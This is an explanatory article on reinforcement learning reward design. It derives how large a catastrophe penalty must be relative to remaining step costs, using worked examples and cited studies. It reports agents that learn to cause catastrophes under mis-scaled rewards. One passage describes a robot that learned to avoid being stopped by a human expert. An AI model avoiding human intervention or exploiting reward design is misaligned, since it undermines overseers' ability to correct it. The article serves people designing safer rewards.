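# How Large a Catastrophe Penalty Must Be Compared with the Cost an Agent Still Faces

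## Why would an agent prefer a catastrophe to carrying on?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Rewards are numbers that a designer assigns to events, positive for those the agent should bring about and negative for those it should avoid. Researchers have trained walking robots, game players and animated characters this way. Most such tasks include some outcome that should never happen, such as a robot driving off a ledge or burning out a motor. Designers commonly handle such a catastrophe by ending the attempt immediately and giving the agent a one-off terminal penalty, P.

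That arrangement can fail when designers also give the agent a small penalty for every step it operates, as they often do to save time and fuel or reduce wear. These step penalties end when the attempt does. If P is smaller than the sum of the step penalties still to come, the catastrophe gives the agent a smaller total penalty than carrying on, and a learner that works properly will learn to cause it.

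### The terms

Suppose a delivery robot moves around a warehouse. Its *state* is its situation at one moment, which here is its location. An *action* is a move it can make from there. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and training adjusts that rule. After each action the robot receives a reward. In this example every reward is negative. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the step cost, written c, is 1.

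An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the start to whatever ends it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode. Many learners give later rewards less weight, which is called discounting. They multiply a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. With γ = 1, there is no discounting, so the return is a plain sum.

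The *value* of a state is the average return a policy collects from that state onward. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) use this standard definition in *ROSARL*, a paper on safety penalties, and call a policy optimal if it has the highest value from every state. When all rewards are costs, the value is the average remaining cost with a minus sign. Saying that an agent "prefers" one course to another means only that the first has the higher return.

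### What the end of an episode is worth

Most current learners do not wait for an episode to finish before they learn from it. They keep an estimate V of the value of each state, and after every step they nudge the estimate for the state they just left towards a target:

- if the episode goes on, the target is r + γV(next state);
- if the step ended the episode, the target is r alone.

The second line amounts to giving everything after the end of an episode a value of zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) describes this as standard practice, built into the common software libraries. For an episode that has truly ended, zero is exact because no rewards follow.

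Whether a reward of zero is good or bad for the agent depends on the future it replaces. The test suite *DERAIL* (2020) includes a very simple task that shows this. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or it can enter a third state that ends the episode early. In one version every reward is +1, so the agent should keep moving between the two states. In an otherwise identical version every reward is −1, so it should end the episode at once.

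When each step brings a positive reward, then, ending the episode acts as a penalty even if no explicit penalty is set. *DeepMimic* (2018), which taught physical skills to simulated characters, used this effect to discourage falling. An episode ended when the character's torso or head touched the ground, and the character received zero reward for the rest of it. The effect can be strong enough to interfere with the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could stop a robot mid-task. The researchers tried treating each stop as the end of the episode, with zero reward for being stopped and therefore no explicit penalty. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, because a stop cut it off from its other rewards, and it became less successful at the task as a result.

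With step costs, the zero value after termination instead favors ending the episode, because zero is better than any future that consists only of costs. Only the terminal penalty discourages the agent from ending it.

### The delivery robot at the ledge

The robot's goal is 40 steps away, and each step costs 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode with no bonus or further cost. The robot is next to a ledge, and driving off it also ends the episode, but that step costs P instead of 1. With no discounting, the robot's total cost is 40 if it continues to the goal and P if it drives off the ledge now.

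Suppose the designer picks P = 30, a penalty thirty times as large as any other number in the reward. The best policy is still to drive off, because driving off returns −30 and delivering returns −40.

The agent has correctly learned the policy with the highest return. Longer training or a better algorithm would only make it drive over the ledge more reliably. The fault lies in the relative size of two numbers the designer chose, the penalty for falling and the penalty for each step. The designer meant the fall never to happen, but P = 30 penalizes it only as much as thirty steps of driving.

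The comparison depends on how far the robot is from its goal, because each remaining step adds 1 to the cost of delivering, up to 40 at 40 steps away. A robot that starts 20 steps from its goal, with the same ledge beside it and the same P, will deliver because 20 is less than 30. A designer who tested the reward only on short errands would not see the problem.

*ROSARL* contains a still smaller example of the same thing. Its authors set up a chain of four states in which each ordinary step has a reward of −1, the unsafe state lies nearer than the goal, and (in the version without chance) the goal is two steps off. With a penalty of 1 for the unsafe state, the optimal policy walks straight into it. Once the penalty exceeds 2, the optimal policy goes to the goal. The 2 is the cost of getting there, just as the 40 is for the robot. (In a task that never ends, the sum to beat turns out to be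 c/(1−γ).)

With a general step cost c, delivering costs 40c, so the robot drives off whenever P is less than 40c. Dividing by c turns this into P/c < 40. The two numbers matter only through their ratio:

| Step cost c | Penalty P | Cost of delivering | P/c | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | drive off |
| 10 | 300 | 400 | 30 | drive off |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 50 | deliver |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 25 | drive off |
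| 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 60 | deliver |

The second row multiplies everything in the first by ten, and the best policy is the same. So a designer who sees the robot go over the ledge can't fix this by scaling up the whole reward. Raising only the penalty P, or lowering only the step cost c, can change the best policy. Whether a penalty of 300 is large therefore depends on the step cost.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it can affect how well a learner finds that policy in practice. Irpan (2018), in an essay on the difficulties of deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks), cites a finding by Henderson and colleagues that this kind of scaling can change performance a good deal.

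Adding a constant, by contrast, can reverse the agent's preference. If we add 1 to the reward of every ordinary step, each of the robot's steps has a reward of 0, so delivering returns 0 and even P = 1 would keep the robot off the ledge. If we subtract 1 instead, delivering returns −80. The constant changes the return of a long episode far more than that of a short one because it is added at every step.

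Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. They define death as receiving no further observations or rewards, and show that it has a value of zero. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore makes the agent seek death instead of avoiding it, because the value of death stays at zero. Poor training cannot explain this behaviour, because the agent has nothing left to learn.

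### Trained agents that ended their episodes

Kobayashi tested nearly the same shift experimentally. He used a standard simulated benchmark in which the agent balances a double pendulum, receives a positive reward of at most 10 per step, and ends the episode if the pendulum falls. He trained some agents on the original reward and others with 10 subtracted from every step, which made each step's reward zero or negative. He added no penalty for the fall, so P was zero. He used two learning algorithms, based on the widely used methods PPO and SAC, with 2,000 training episodes and 12 random seeds for each case.

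The two algorithms reached average scores of about 5,500 and 8,660 on the original reward, but both scored about 36 on the shifted one. The scores of 36 must be on the original scale, since negative rewards can't add up to a positive score. The original reward is 10 or slightly less per step, so 36 is about four steps of balancing before the fall.

Kobayashi describes this as a failure to learn the optimal policy, and he notes that in theory such an offset should leave the optimal policy unchanged. That is true of a task that never ends, but not of this one. The benchmark normally allows 1,000 steps, and the best agents in the study scored about 9,360. The shift subtracts 10 per step, so their performance is now worth about 9,360 − 10,000 = −640, while falling after four steps is worth about 36 − 40 = −4. Discounting shrinks the first figure, but at ordinary discount factors it does not reverse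 the order. Under the shifted reward, the agents that fell at once therefore did better than an agent that balanced for all 1,000 steps.

He also tested removing the zero, so that the learner kept using its value estimate after the fall. The SAC-based agents then scored about 6,440 on the shifted reward, up from 36, which is good evidence that the zero had caused the low score. The PPO-based agents scored only 61, but they also did badly with this change on the original reward.

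The same thing happened on hardware. Kobayashi hung a chain of five motorised joints from a bar and trained it to swing in a synchronised way, with a reward that was always negative. The episode ended in failure if the current in any motor exceeded 1 ampere. Over three trials, the learner that assigned zero value to everything after the episode ended showed what he calls "convergence to the failure state as fast as possible".

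A better-known case has simpler numbers but weaker documentation. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the ChinAI newsletter's translation of Chinese press coverage, describes a game in which a wolf learns to catch sheep. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, which killed it, and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, it was running into the rock. A collision loses as many points as ten seconds of chasing, so a wolf that would otherwise chase for longer than that and catch nothing scores higher by hitting the rock at once.

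Unlike the delivery robot, a wolf that can hunt has a better option than the catastrophe, because a sheep caught after a full minute still leaves it with 10 − 6 = 4 points. The rock was the best choice only for a wolf that had not yet learned to catch anything. One of the designers blamed too little training, and with more of it the wolf did learn to catch sheep. At P = 30, no amount of training would give the robot a better option than the catastrophe.

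Irpan reports a similar case second-hand, without reward figures. A colleague was training an agent to navigate a room, and the episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Because penalties inside the room were common and positive reward was hard to get, the agent learned to walk out of bounds.

A learner can get stuck on a policy that causes the catastrophe even when a better policy exists. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) maps how the total cost of a simulated pendulum varies with the settings of its policy. Ending the episode as soon as the pendulum strayed too far from upright created a new local minimum, where the policy drives the pendulum out of bounds to stop the costs. A training method that always moves toward lower cost can settle there. The paper says earlier literature had not stressed this danger enough, and its suggested remedies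 include a termination penalty and a bonus for staying alive.

Step costs encourage an agent to finish quickly, but whether they do harm depends on how many ways an episode can end. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares agents in small grid worlds whose learned rewards were all positive, all negative or balanced around zero. With positive rewards, the agents kept going until time ran out in every world and never learned the task. Negative rewards worked well in the worlds where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a world with several endings, agents with negative rewards had shorter episodes and a lower success rate than those with balanced rewards, because they were ending episodes without finishing the task.

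A walking robot can always end an episode early by falling over. In *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation*, Song, Kim and Scaramuzza (2024) trained a four-legged robot on a reward made up entirely of costs, such as those for missing the commanded speed or tilting the body. They added a terminal penalty of 200 for falling or for lifting the legs above the body. They report that episodes lasted longer and the robot tracked its task better with the penalty, and that reinforcement learning could get stuck in a poor solution without it. The size of the penalty has to be compared with the costs the robot would have kept accumulating if the episode had continued.

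## How large must the penalty be?

The delivery robot needs a penalty above 40 because driving off the ledge lets it avoid a cost of 40. Comparing the penalty with the avoided cost also works for other tasks, with or without discounting. It also gives a simple formula for a designer who knows only the largest step cost.

### Deriving the condition

In some states, the agent can cause the catastrophe on its next step. If P replaces the ordinary cost of that step, causing the catastrophe returns −P, while carrying on safely returns −K, where K is the remaining cost from that state. The agent therefore prefers to carry on when P > K. The designer sets one P for the whole task, so P must exceed the largest K among these states.

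Designers seldom know K, but they usually know c, because they chose it. If the episode has at most H steps left, then

K ≤ c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(H−1)c.

Call the right-hand side S. Multiplying S by γ turns each term into the next one, so S and γS share every term except the first term of S and the last term of γS. Subtracting gives S − γS = c − γ^H c, and therefore

S = c(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ).

If the task never ends, γ^H shrinks to zero as H grows, and S becomes c/(1 − γ). The worst-case bound requires P to exceed this amount. For c = 1 and γ = 0.99, S is 33.1 over 40 steps and 100 if the task never ends. Without discounting, every term equals c, so S is Hc, which is 40 for the robot.

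*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) uses the undiscounted form. Its agent solves optimisation problems and decides at each step whether to call an expensive simulator. Each call costs 1, and an episode allows at most L calls. Without a penalty for failure, the agent could get the best possible return, zero, by never calling the simulator and never solving anything. The penalty for a failed episode is therefore (L − l) + 1, where l is the number of calls already made. L − l is the largest cost the agent could still have incurred, and the extra 1 makes failure strictly worse than success. Every failed episode then costs L + 1 in total, while a successful one costs at most L. A fixed penalty would have to exceed L, because the agent can fail before making any calls.

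Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, reach the condition for endless tasks by a different route. They study tasks with obstacles, goals and ordinary "background" states, and they require

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal.

Writing −P for the obstacle's reward and −c for the background reward turns the left half into P > c/(1 − γ). Part of their proof compares hitting the obstacle now with hitting it one step later. Hitting it now costs P. Waiting costs c for the extra step and then γP, so waiting saves

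P − (c + γP) = (1 − γ)P − c.

This is positive exactly when P > c/(1 − γ). Above that bound, even an agent that is certain to hit the obstacle gains by delaying it. Without discounting, waiting adds c to the agent's total loss without reducing the penalty, so an agent that will eventually hit the obstacle does better to hit it immediately, however large P is.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rewards that make the catastrophe merely the worst single event, as it was for the robot at P = 30. In a small grid with γ = 0.9, they gave lava a reward of −1, ordinary squares −0.9 and the goal 0, so P is 1 and c/(1 − γ) is 9. The best policy under these rewards was *dominated*, meaning that another policy reached the goal at least as early and stayed out of the lava at least as long, and did strictly better on one of the two. They then drew 1,000 sets of rewards at random, always ranking lava below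 ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal. Of these, 90.5% produced a dominated policy. The percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, but a figure this high suggests that the problem is common.

### What the agent pays on the fatal step

The derivation assumed that P replaces the cost of the step that causes the catastrophe. Many reward functions add P to that cost instead. The catastrophe then costs c + P, which must exceed c/(1 − γ), so the condition becomes

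P > c/(1 − γ) − c = γc/(1 − γ).

The threshold falls by exactly one step cost, from 100 to 99 in the example above.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) applies the penalty when the system arrives in the failure state, one step after the action that took it there. If the failure state has no ordinary cost, the agent incurs c for the action and γP for the arrival. The condition c + γP > c/(1 − γ) again simplifies to P > c/(1 − γ).

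The discrepancy can be much larger when the penalty is repeated. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) assumes in its theory that an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives a penalty C at every step forever. Those penalties add up to C/(1 − γ). If every ordinary step has the same cost c, the paper's condition reduces to C > c. With c = 1 and the paper's discount factor of 0.99, any C above 1 is enough, which corresponds to a one-off penalty above 100. In the experiments, the episode ends at the unsafe state, but that state has a value of −C/(1 − γ) instead of the usual zero. Using the paper's C as an ordinary terminal penalty would make the penalty a hundred times too small.

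| What the agent pays | Cost of an immediate catastrophe | Condition | Threshold for c = 1, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P instead of the step cost | P | P > c/(1 − γ) | 100 |
| P on top of the step cost | c + P | P > γc/(1 − γ) | 99 |
| Step cost now, P on the next step | c + γP | P > c/(1 − γ) | 100 |
| C at every step forever | C/(1 − γ) | C > c | 1 |

### When a smaller penalty is enough

A penalty P > c/(1 − γ) is sufficient whenever the agent can carry on safely and the penalty immediately follows the fatal choice. It is also necessary if the agent can cause the catastrophe immediately from the state with the largest remaining cost, and every later step from there costs c. Many tasks don't meet both of these last two conditions. The robot's steps each cost c, but only 40 of them remain, so with γ = 0.99 the penalty only has to exceed 33.1, although c/(1 − γ) is 100.

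The required penalty also depends on where the ledge is. If the ledge runs beside only the last 10 steps of the route and there is no discounting, a penalty just above 10 is enough even for a robot that starts 40 steps from the goal. The robot has to take the first 30 steps whether it falls or reaches the goal, so falling can save it at most the last 10.

Zhou and colleagues' grid contains a similar case. With rewards of −1 for lava, −0.1 for ordinary squares and +1 for the goal, P and c/(1 − γ) both equal 1, so the strict inequality fails. The best policy was still not a dominated one, because the agent could reach a goal worth having and so never faced an endless run of step costs.

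Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic systems. They assume that once failure is unavoidable, there is a limit on how long the agent can delay it. Under this assumption, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe, and so does any larger one. Their proof compares the best return from any doomed state with the worst return from any safe state, even when the agent could never move directly between the two, so their threshold is generally higher than the penalty a task needs.

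In one of their examples, though, it is exact. A robot drives along a shelf and pays 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can stop for free. If falling off takes no time, the threshold is

τ(1 − e^(−L/(vτ))),

where L/v is the time it takes to drive the length of the shelf and τ is the time scale of the discounting. This is the H-step sum in continuous time. It is exact because the robot at the ledge is both as far as it can be from the free stopping place and able to fall at once.

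Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, study planning problems in which the agent can end up unable to reach its goal. They let the agent stop in any state by accepting a penalty D, which it does wherever the expected remaining cost is above D. They prove that there is a smallest threshold for D above which the best policies are the same as for an infinite penalty. They know of no principled way to choose D in advance, but say it is usually easy to guess by inspecting the problem. D = 500 was large enough for all 21 of their benchmark problems.

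They also give an example in which two actions tie. One costs 3 and always reaches the goal, and the other costs 1 but has an even chance of leaving the agent stuck. At D = 4 the risky action costs 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 on average, so both actions are optimal, even though the risky one fails half the time. The robot has the same problem at P = 40. A learner's choice between tied options depends on small errors in its estimates, so P has to be strictly larger than the cost it is meant to outweigh.

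### Best, current and worst remaining cost

The remaining cost depends on what the agent does next, and so far the robot has driven straight to its goal. It can't do that when training begins. Suppose a beginner wanders for about 400 steps before it happens on the goal:

| What the robot does next | Steps | Remaining cost, γ = 1 | Remaining cost, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the best safe policy | 40 | 40 | 33.1 |
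| Follows its current policy, as a beginner | 400 | 400 | 98.2 |
| Never reaches the goal | no end | unlimited | 100 |

Without discounting, the *optimal* policy is safe if P exceeds the best safe policy's cost, which is 40 here. Training can still favor an unsafe policy at P = 60, because many learners, including PPO, estimate the return of their current policy and then shift toward actions that look better. For the beginner, carrying on has an expected return of about −400, while driving off the ledge gives −60, so training moves it toward the ledge. Once it drives off regularly, it gathers little experience of the route beyond, so its poor estimate of that route is unlikely to improve. Exploration may still correct the behavior, as more training did for the wolf that had learned to run into a rock.

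How serious this is depends on the learning method. Zhou and colleagues point out that step penalties encourage an agent to try new actions if its estimates all start at zero, because an untried action then appears to carry no penalty. Q-learning scores an action by assuming the agent will make the best-known choices afterwards. If a Q-learning robot keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, starts them all at zero and faces no chance events, its estimate for delivering can never drop below the true optimum of −40. P = 60 would then eventually keep the robot off the ledge, no matter how badly it wandered at first.

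A designer who can't rely on such a method has good reason to set P above the worst possible remaining cost. With γ = 0.99, no policy, even a random one, can accumulate more than 100 in step costs. If P is 101, the ledge is never the better choice during training, provided the agent's estimates are accurate. An agent early in training that will still fall off eventually would also gain by falling later, according to Zhou and colleagues' argument about waiting. But this penalty is about three times the 33.1 that the optimal policy requires.

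Thomas and colleagues choose the size of their penalty by comparing the most an unsafe action could earn with r_min/(1 − γ), the return from receiving the smallest possible reward forever. This return is the least a safe future could be worth, and a designer can calculate it without knowing the environment or what the agent will learn.

Without discounting, the worst case has no limit unless something else ends the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only policies that are sure to finish. They define the *diameter* of a task as the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, across all starting states and all such policies. If actions are deterministic, their penalty is in effect the diameter times the gap between the largest and smallest reward.

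The diameter still does not cover every beginner, because it is defined only for policies with one fixed action per state. In a warehouse of 500 squares where moves always succeed, such a policy either finishes within 500 steps or loops forever. A beginner that chooses moves at random can take far longer than 500 steps and still finish.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also present their threshold as exact, meaning that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe whatever the task's rewards are. This can't be true in general. If an agent is one step from a goal worth +1 and one step from an unsafe state, with no other rewards, their formula gives a penalty of 1, but the agent heads for the goal even if the penalty is zero.

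### What positive rewards change

When some rewards are positive, K is the remaining step costs minus the remaining positive rewards. The condition is still P > K, but K can now be negative. Suppose the robot earns a bonus of 50 on reaching its goal. Without discounting, delivering from 40 steps away returns 50 − 40 = +10, which beats falling even with P = 0. From 60 steps away it returns −10, so the penalty must exceed 10. Discounting shrinks the bonus more than the costs that come before it. With γ = 0.99, the bonus is worth 33.8 at the start of the 40-step trip, barely more than the discounted costs of 33.1.

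If the best safe policy has a positive value in every state, the agent has no reason to cause the catastrophe merely to escape step costs. It may still have other reasons, such as a reward it can collect only on the way to the catastrophe. The bonus for reaching the goal also does not influence an agent early in training that has never reached it.

Massiani and colleagues find that adding positive rewards in safe states never raises their threshold and can lower it, while negative rewards there can raise it. If the only reward is a positive one for completing the task, any penalty above zero is enough.

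Designers of walking robots often add an *alive bonus*, a fixed reward b for every step before a fall. An agent that falls after T steps has collected b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) in bonuses, which we can rewrite as

b/(1 − γ) − γ^T × b/(1 − γ).

The first term is the same whatever the agent does. The second is exactly the amount that a terminal penalty of b/(1 − γ) after T steps would subtract from the agent's return. In a task that only a fall can end, an alive bonus of 1 with γ = 0.99 therefore has the same effect as a terminal penalty of 100. Thomas and colleagues removed the alive bonus from the task reward for three simulated robots so that it would not already encode the safety objective they wanted to test.

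An alive bonus and a catastrophe penalty are no longer interchangeable when reaching a goal also ends the episode, because the bonus then discourages reaching the goal too. The right half of Zhou and colleagues' condition sets a minimum goal reward to prevent this. If an ordinary step is worth +0.5 after costs and γ = 0.99, the goal must be worth more than 0.5/0.01 = 50, or the agent will do better by never finishing.

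Another option is to convert every cost x into a reward e^(−x), which lies between 0 and 1. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* suggests combining this with early termination, since the designer then has no termination penalty to tune. However, the conversion slowed optimisation in the paper's pendulum tests.

*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) chooses the sign of the reward according to how an episode can end. It uses only negative rewards for a landing task, because ending an episode generally meant success, and positive rewards for two tasks of fixed length. If a crash also ends the landing task, the designer again needs a crash penalty larger than the cost of continuing to a proper landing.

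## How does the required penalty grow with task length and discounting?

Apart from the step cost, the worst-case bound depends on how many steps the task can last and on how quickly discounting shrinks the later ones. For c = 1, P has to exceed these amounts:

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | No end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63.4 | 100 | 100 |
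| 0.999 | 1,000 | 95.2 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 952 | 10,000 |
| 1 | unlimited | 100 | 1,000 | no finite amount |

Each additional 9 in the discount factor multiplies the last column by ten, which is easy to overlook because the factors look almost alike. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the bound for an endless task from 100 to 200. With P = 150, an agent that stayed off the ledge at γ = 0.99 may therefore start driving off it at γ = 0.995.

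The required penalty depends mainly on the shorter of the task length, H, and the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The sum has H terms, none larger than c, so it can't exceed Hc, and it can't exceed c/(1 − γ) either. It is always at least about 63% of the smaller of these two limits, and is closest to 63% when they are equal, as they are for 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. A designer can therefore use the smaller limit as a quick estimate that is never too low. For example, extending a task from 1,000 steps to a million at γ = 0.99 leaves the required penalty at 100, while extending it from 100 steps to 1,000 at γ = 0.9999 raises the penalty almost tenfold.

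A low discount factor keeps the required penalty small. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 11 is enough for a task of any length. But a goal bonus 40 steps away then has only about 1.5% of its full weight, so the agent has little reason to pursue it. The penalty can also stay this small only if it immediately follows the fatal choice, because discounting shrinks a delayed penalty too.

### The need falls as the end approaches

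In a task of fixed length, the agent has less and less left to pay. In a 1,000-step task with c = 1, the penalty has to exceed these amounts as the steps run out:

| Steps left | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 394 | 500 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 95.2 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A constant P has to meet the requirement at the first step (top row), so it is larger than necessary at every later step. Without discounting, the average requirement over the episode is 500.5, about half the requirement at the first step. With γ = 0.99, the excess is negligible for more than half the episode, because the requirement stays above 99 until about 460 steps remain.

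A penalty that is too small fails at the start of the episode. With P = 500 and no discounting, ending the episode during the first 500 steps costs less than continuing, while ending it later costs more.

The penalty can instead shrink along with the remaining cost, as it does in *Simulating, Fast and Slow*. Suppose the penalty with n steps left is the n-step sum S(n) plus a small margin m. Causing the catastrophe now costs S(n) + m. Causing it one step later costs c + γ(S(n − 1) + m), which simplifies to S(n) + γm. Waiting another step therefore always lowers the agent's total cost slightly.

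That is not true of a constant penalty just above the 1,000-step bound. At γ = 0.999 and P = 633, waiting one step costs 1 and reduces the discounted penalty by only 0.633, so an agent that is going to fall anyway does better to fall at once. But with a shrinking penalty, the agent has to know how many steps remain. Otherwise, the same fall in the same place appears to carry a different penalty each time.

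### What happens at a time limit

Most training runs cut off an episode after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes tasks that last for a fixed period from tasks that could go on indefinitely, where the limit only restarts the agent often to give it more varied experience. The learner's target for the last step should be the reward r alone if the task ends there, and r + γV(next state), as on any other step, if the task could continue.

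If a learner treats the time limit as a real end, the penalty only has to exceed the finite bound, which is 632 for 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. A learner that estimates value beyond the cut-off also counts the costs it would incur after it, so the penalty has to exceed the endless-task bound of 1,000. That requirement doesn't fall as the cut-off approaches. At P = 700, the first learner avoids the ledge and the second drives off it. The second result would look like a bug in the training logs, because the recorded discounted cost of a full episode is 632 and the penalty for a fall is 700. Without discounting, no finite penalty is enough for a learner that estimates beyond the limit, unless something else ends the task.

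Pardo and colleagues show the effect of this choice in a small grid with three-step episodes, where the reward is -1 for moving, 0 for staying put, and 50 or 20 for reaching one of two goals. An agent that treats the limit as real and can see the remaining time goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time, and otherwise stays where it is. An agent that estimates value beyond the limit heads for the goal worth 50 from anywhere in the grid. They also trained a simulated hopping robot in episodes of only 200 steps, estimating value beyond the limit, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

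Many learners treat the time limit as a real ending but don't observe how much time remains, which was the default setup in the benchmarks that Pardo and colleagues used. Suppose such an agent stays in one state for all 1,000 steps. The episode ends on one step in a thousand, and to the agent the ending looks random. With one-step targets, its value estimate settles where V = −1 + 0.999γV, which at γ = 0.999 is about −500. The agent therefore acts as if the remaining discounted cost were always 500, when it is actually 632 at the start and 1 at the end. At P = 400, it would choose the ledge even with ten steps left. Pardo and colleagues found that adding the remaining time to the input made PPO perform better and more stably on a set of 19 simulated control tasks. Without discounting, PPO often diverged drastically when it lacked this input.

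A real time limit also changes how the agent behaves just before the limit. Given a clock and a 300-step limit, the hopping robot learned to leap forward at the last moment to gain distance. The leap would have led to a fall if the simulation had continued, but no terminal penalty, however large, can deter a fall that would happen after the episode ends.

A penalty that repeats at every step adds up to less near the time limit, because fewer steps remain. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can wait, which earns 0, or jump into a trap, which earns 1 immediately and −1 on every later step. Jumping with n steps left returns 1 − (n − 1) = 2 − n, so the best policy is to wait and jump on the last step. The per-step penalty in the theory of Thomas and colleagues would weaken in the same way if a real time limit cut it short, while a one-off penalty P keeps its full size to the end.

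When the only deterrent is the loss of future reward, it also weakens as time runs out. Pardo and colleagues describe a car stuck in a queue that earns a reward of 1 for reaching an exit. Staying in the queue advances the car one slot with probability 50%. Overtaking advances it with probability 80% but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. If the car stays where it is the other 10% of the time, then with one slot to go and two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking from the start. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%, so overtaking is the better choice.

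### Making decisions more often

The designer chooses how long a step lasts, and changing that length changes the bound. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, consider an agent that takes 50 actions a second instead of 10. If γ stays at 0.99, the effective horizon is still 100 steps, but 100 steps now take 2 seconds instead of 10, so the agent becomes more short-sighted.

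To keep the horizon at 10 seconds, γ has to rise. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, set γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the time between decisions and T is the horizon in the same units. For a 10-second horizon this gives 0.99 at 10 decisions a second and 0.998 at 50. Tallec and colleagues raise the old factor to the power of the new step length, measured in old steps, which gives 0.99^(1/5) ≈ 0.998. The effect on the bound depends on what happens to the step cost:

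| Decisions per second | γ | Horizon | Step cost | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 10 s | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 10 s | 1 | 500 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 10 s | 0.2 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 2 s | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 2 s | 0.2 | 20 |

The second row shows what can easily go wrong when a designer speeds up the controller and correctly adjusts γ but leaves a flat cost of 1 on every step. Each second of operation then costs five times as much, so a penalty of 150, which was large enough before the change, is now far too small. If the step cost stands for fuel or time, dividing it by five restores the original bound. But if every decision has a real cost of its own, such as a call to an expensive simulator, the remaining cost has gone up and P has to rise with it.

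Tallec and colleagues scale the discount factor and multiply each reward by the length of the step. That is right for a cost that accumulates over time, but a terminal penalty is a single event, and its size should not depend on how often the controller acts. A designer who multiplies every reward by 0.2 reduces the penalty from 150 to 30, below the bound, which remains at 100. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a further correction, multiplying the whole return by γ. For a fixed step length, this doesn't affect the bound because it shrinks the penalty and the remaining costs by the same factor.

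Step length can vary widely within a single project. Holme and colleagues tried decision intervals from 0.25 to 8 units of simulated time. They kept the horizon at 10 units, which trained better than keeping γ fixed, so the effective horizon ranged from 40 steps down to 1.25. Their reward had no step cost, but if every action had cost 1, the endless-task bound would have varied by a factor of 32 across otherwise similar experiments.

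### Tasks that end at a goal

The delivery robot's task has no discounting and no fixed length, but its remaining cost is still finite because it can reach a goal. Each place where the robot could cause the catastrophe has a shortest safe route to the goal, and the length of the longest of these routes takes the place of 1/(1 − γ). The optimal policy is safe if P exceeds c times that length.

The required penalty can depend more on a warehouse's layout than on its size. On an open floor of 100 by 100 squares, a robot that moves one square at a time needs at most 198 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one, so a penalty of P = 200 is enough for c = 1. If shelves fill every second row, with one gap in each at alternating ends, the robot has to travel along every aisle. The longest route is then about 5,000 steps, and the penalty must be about 25 times larger.

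*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) derives a scale of penalties from a route length. Its agents learn simple tasks separately and combine them, for example to reach a sphere that is not purple. Some regions are unwanted, but crossing one doesn't end the episode. For every pair of regions, the method considers the shortest routes that cross as few unwanted regions as possible. The longest of these routes determines a number C_p, the *penalty multiplier*, and each step in an unwanted region is penalized C_p times as much as an ordinary step.

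C_p is roughly the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid an unwanted region. The formal definition allows C_p to equal the length of the longest route, which could leave a tie between avoiding the region and entering it, so the informal advice to make C_p larger is safer.

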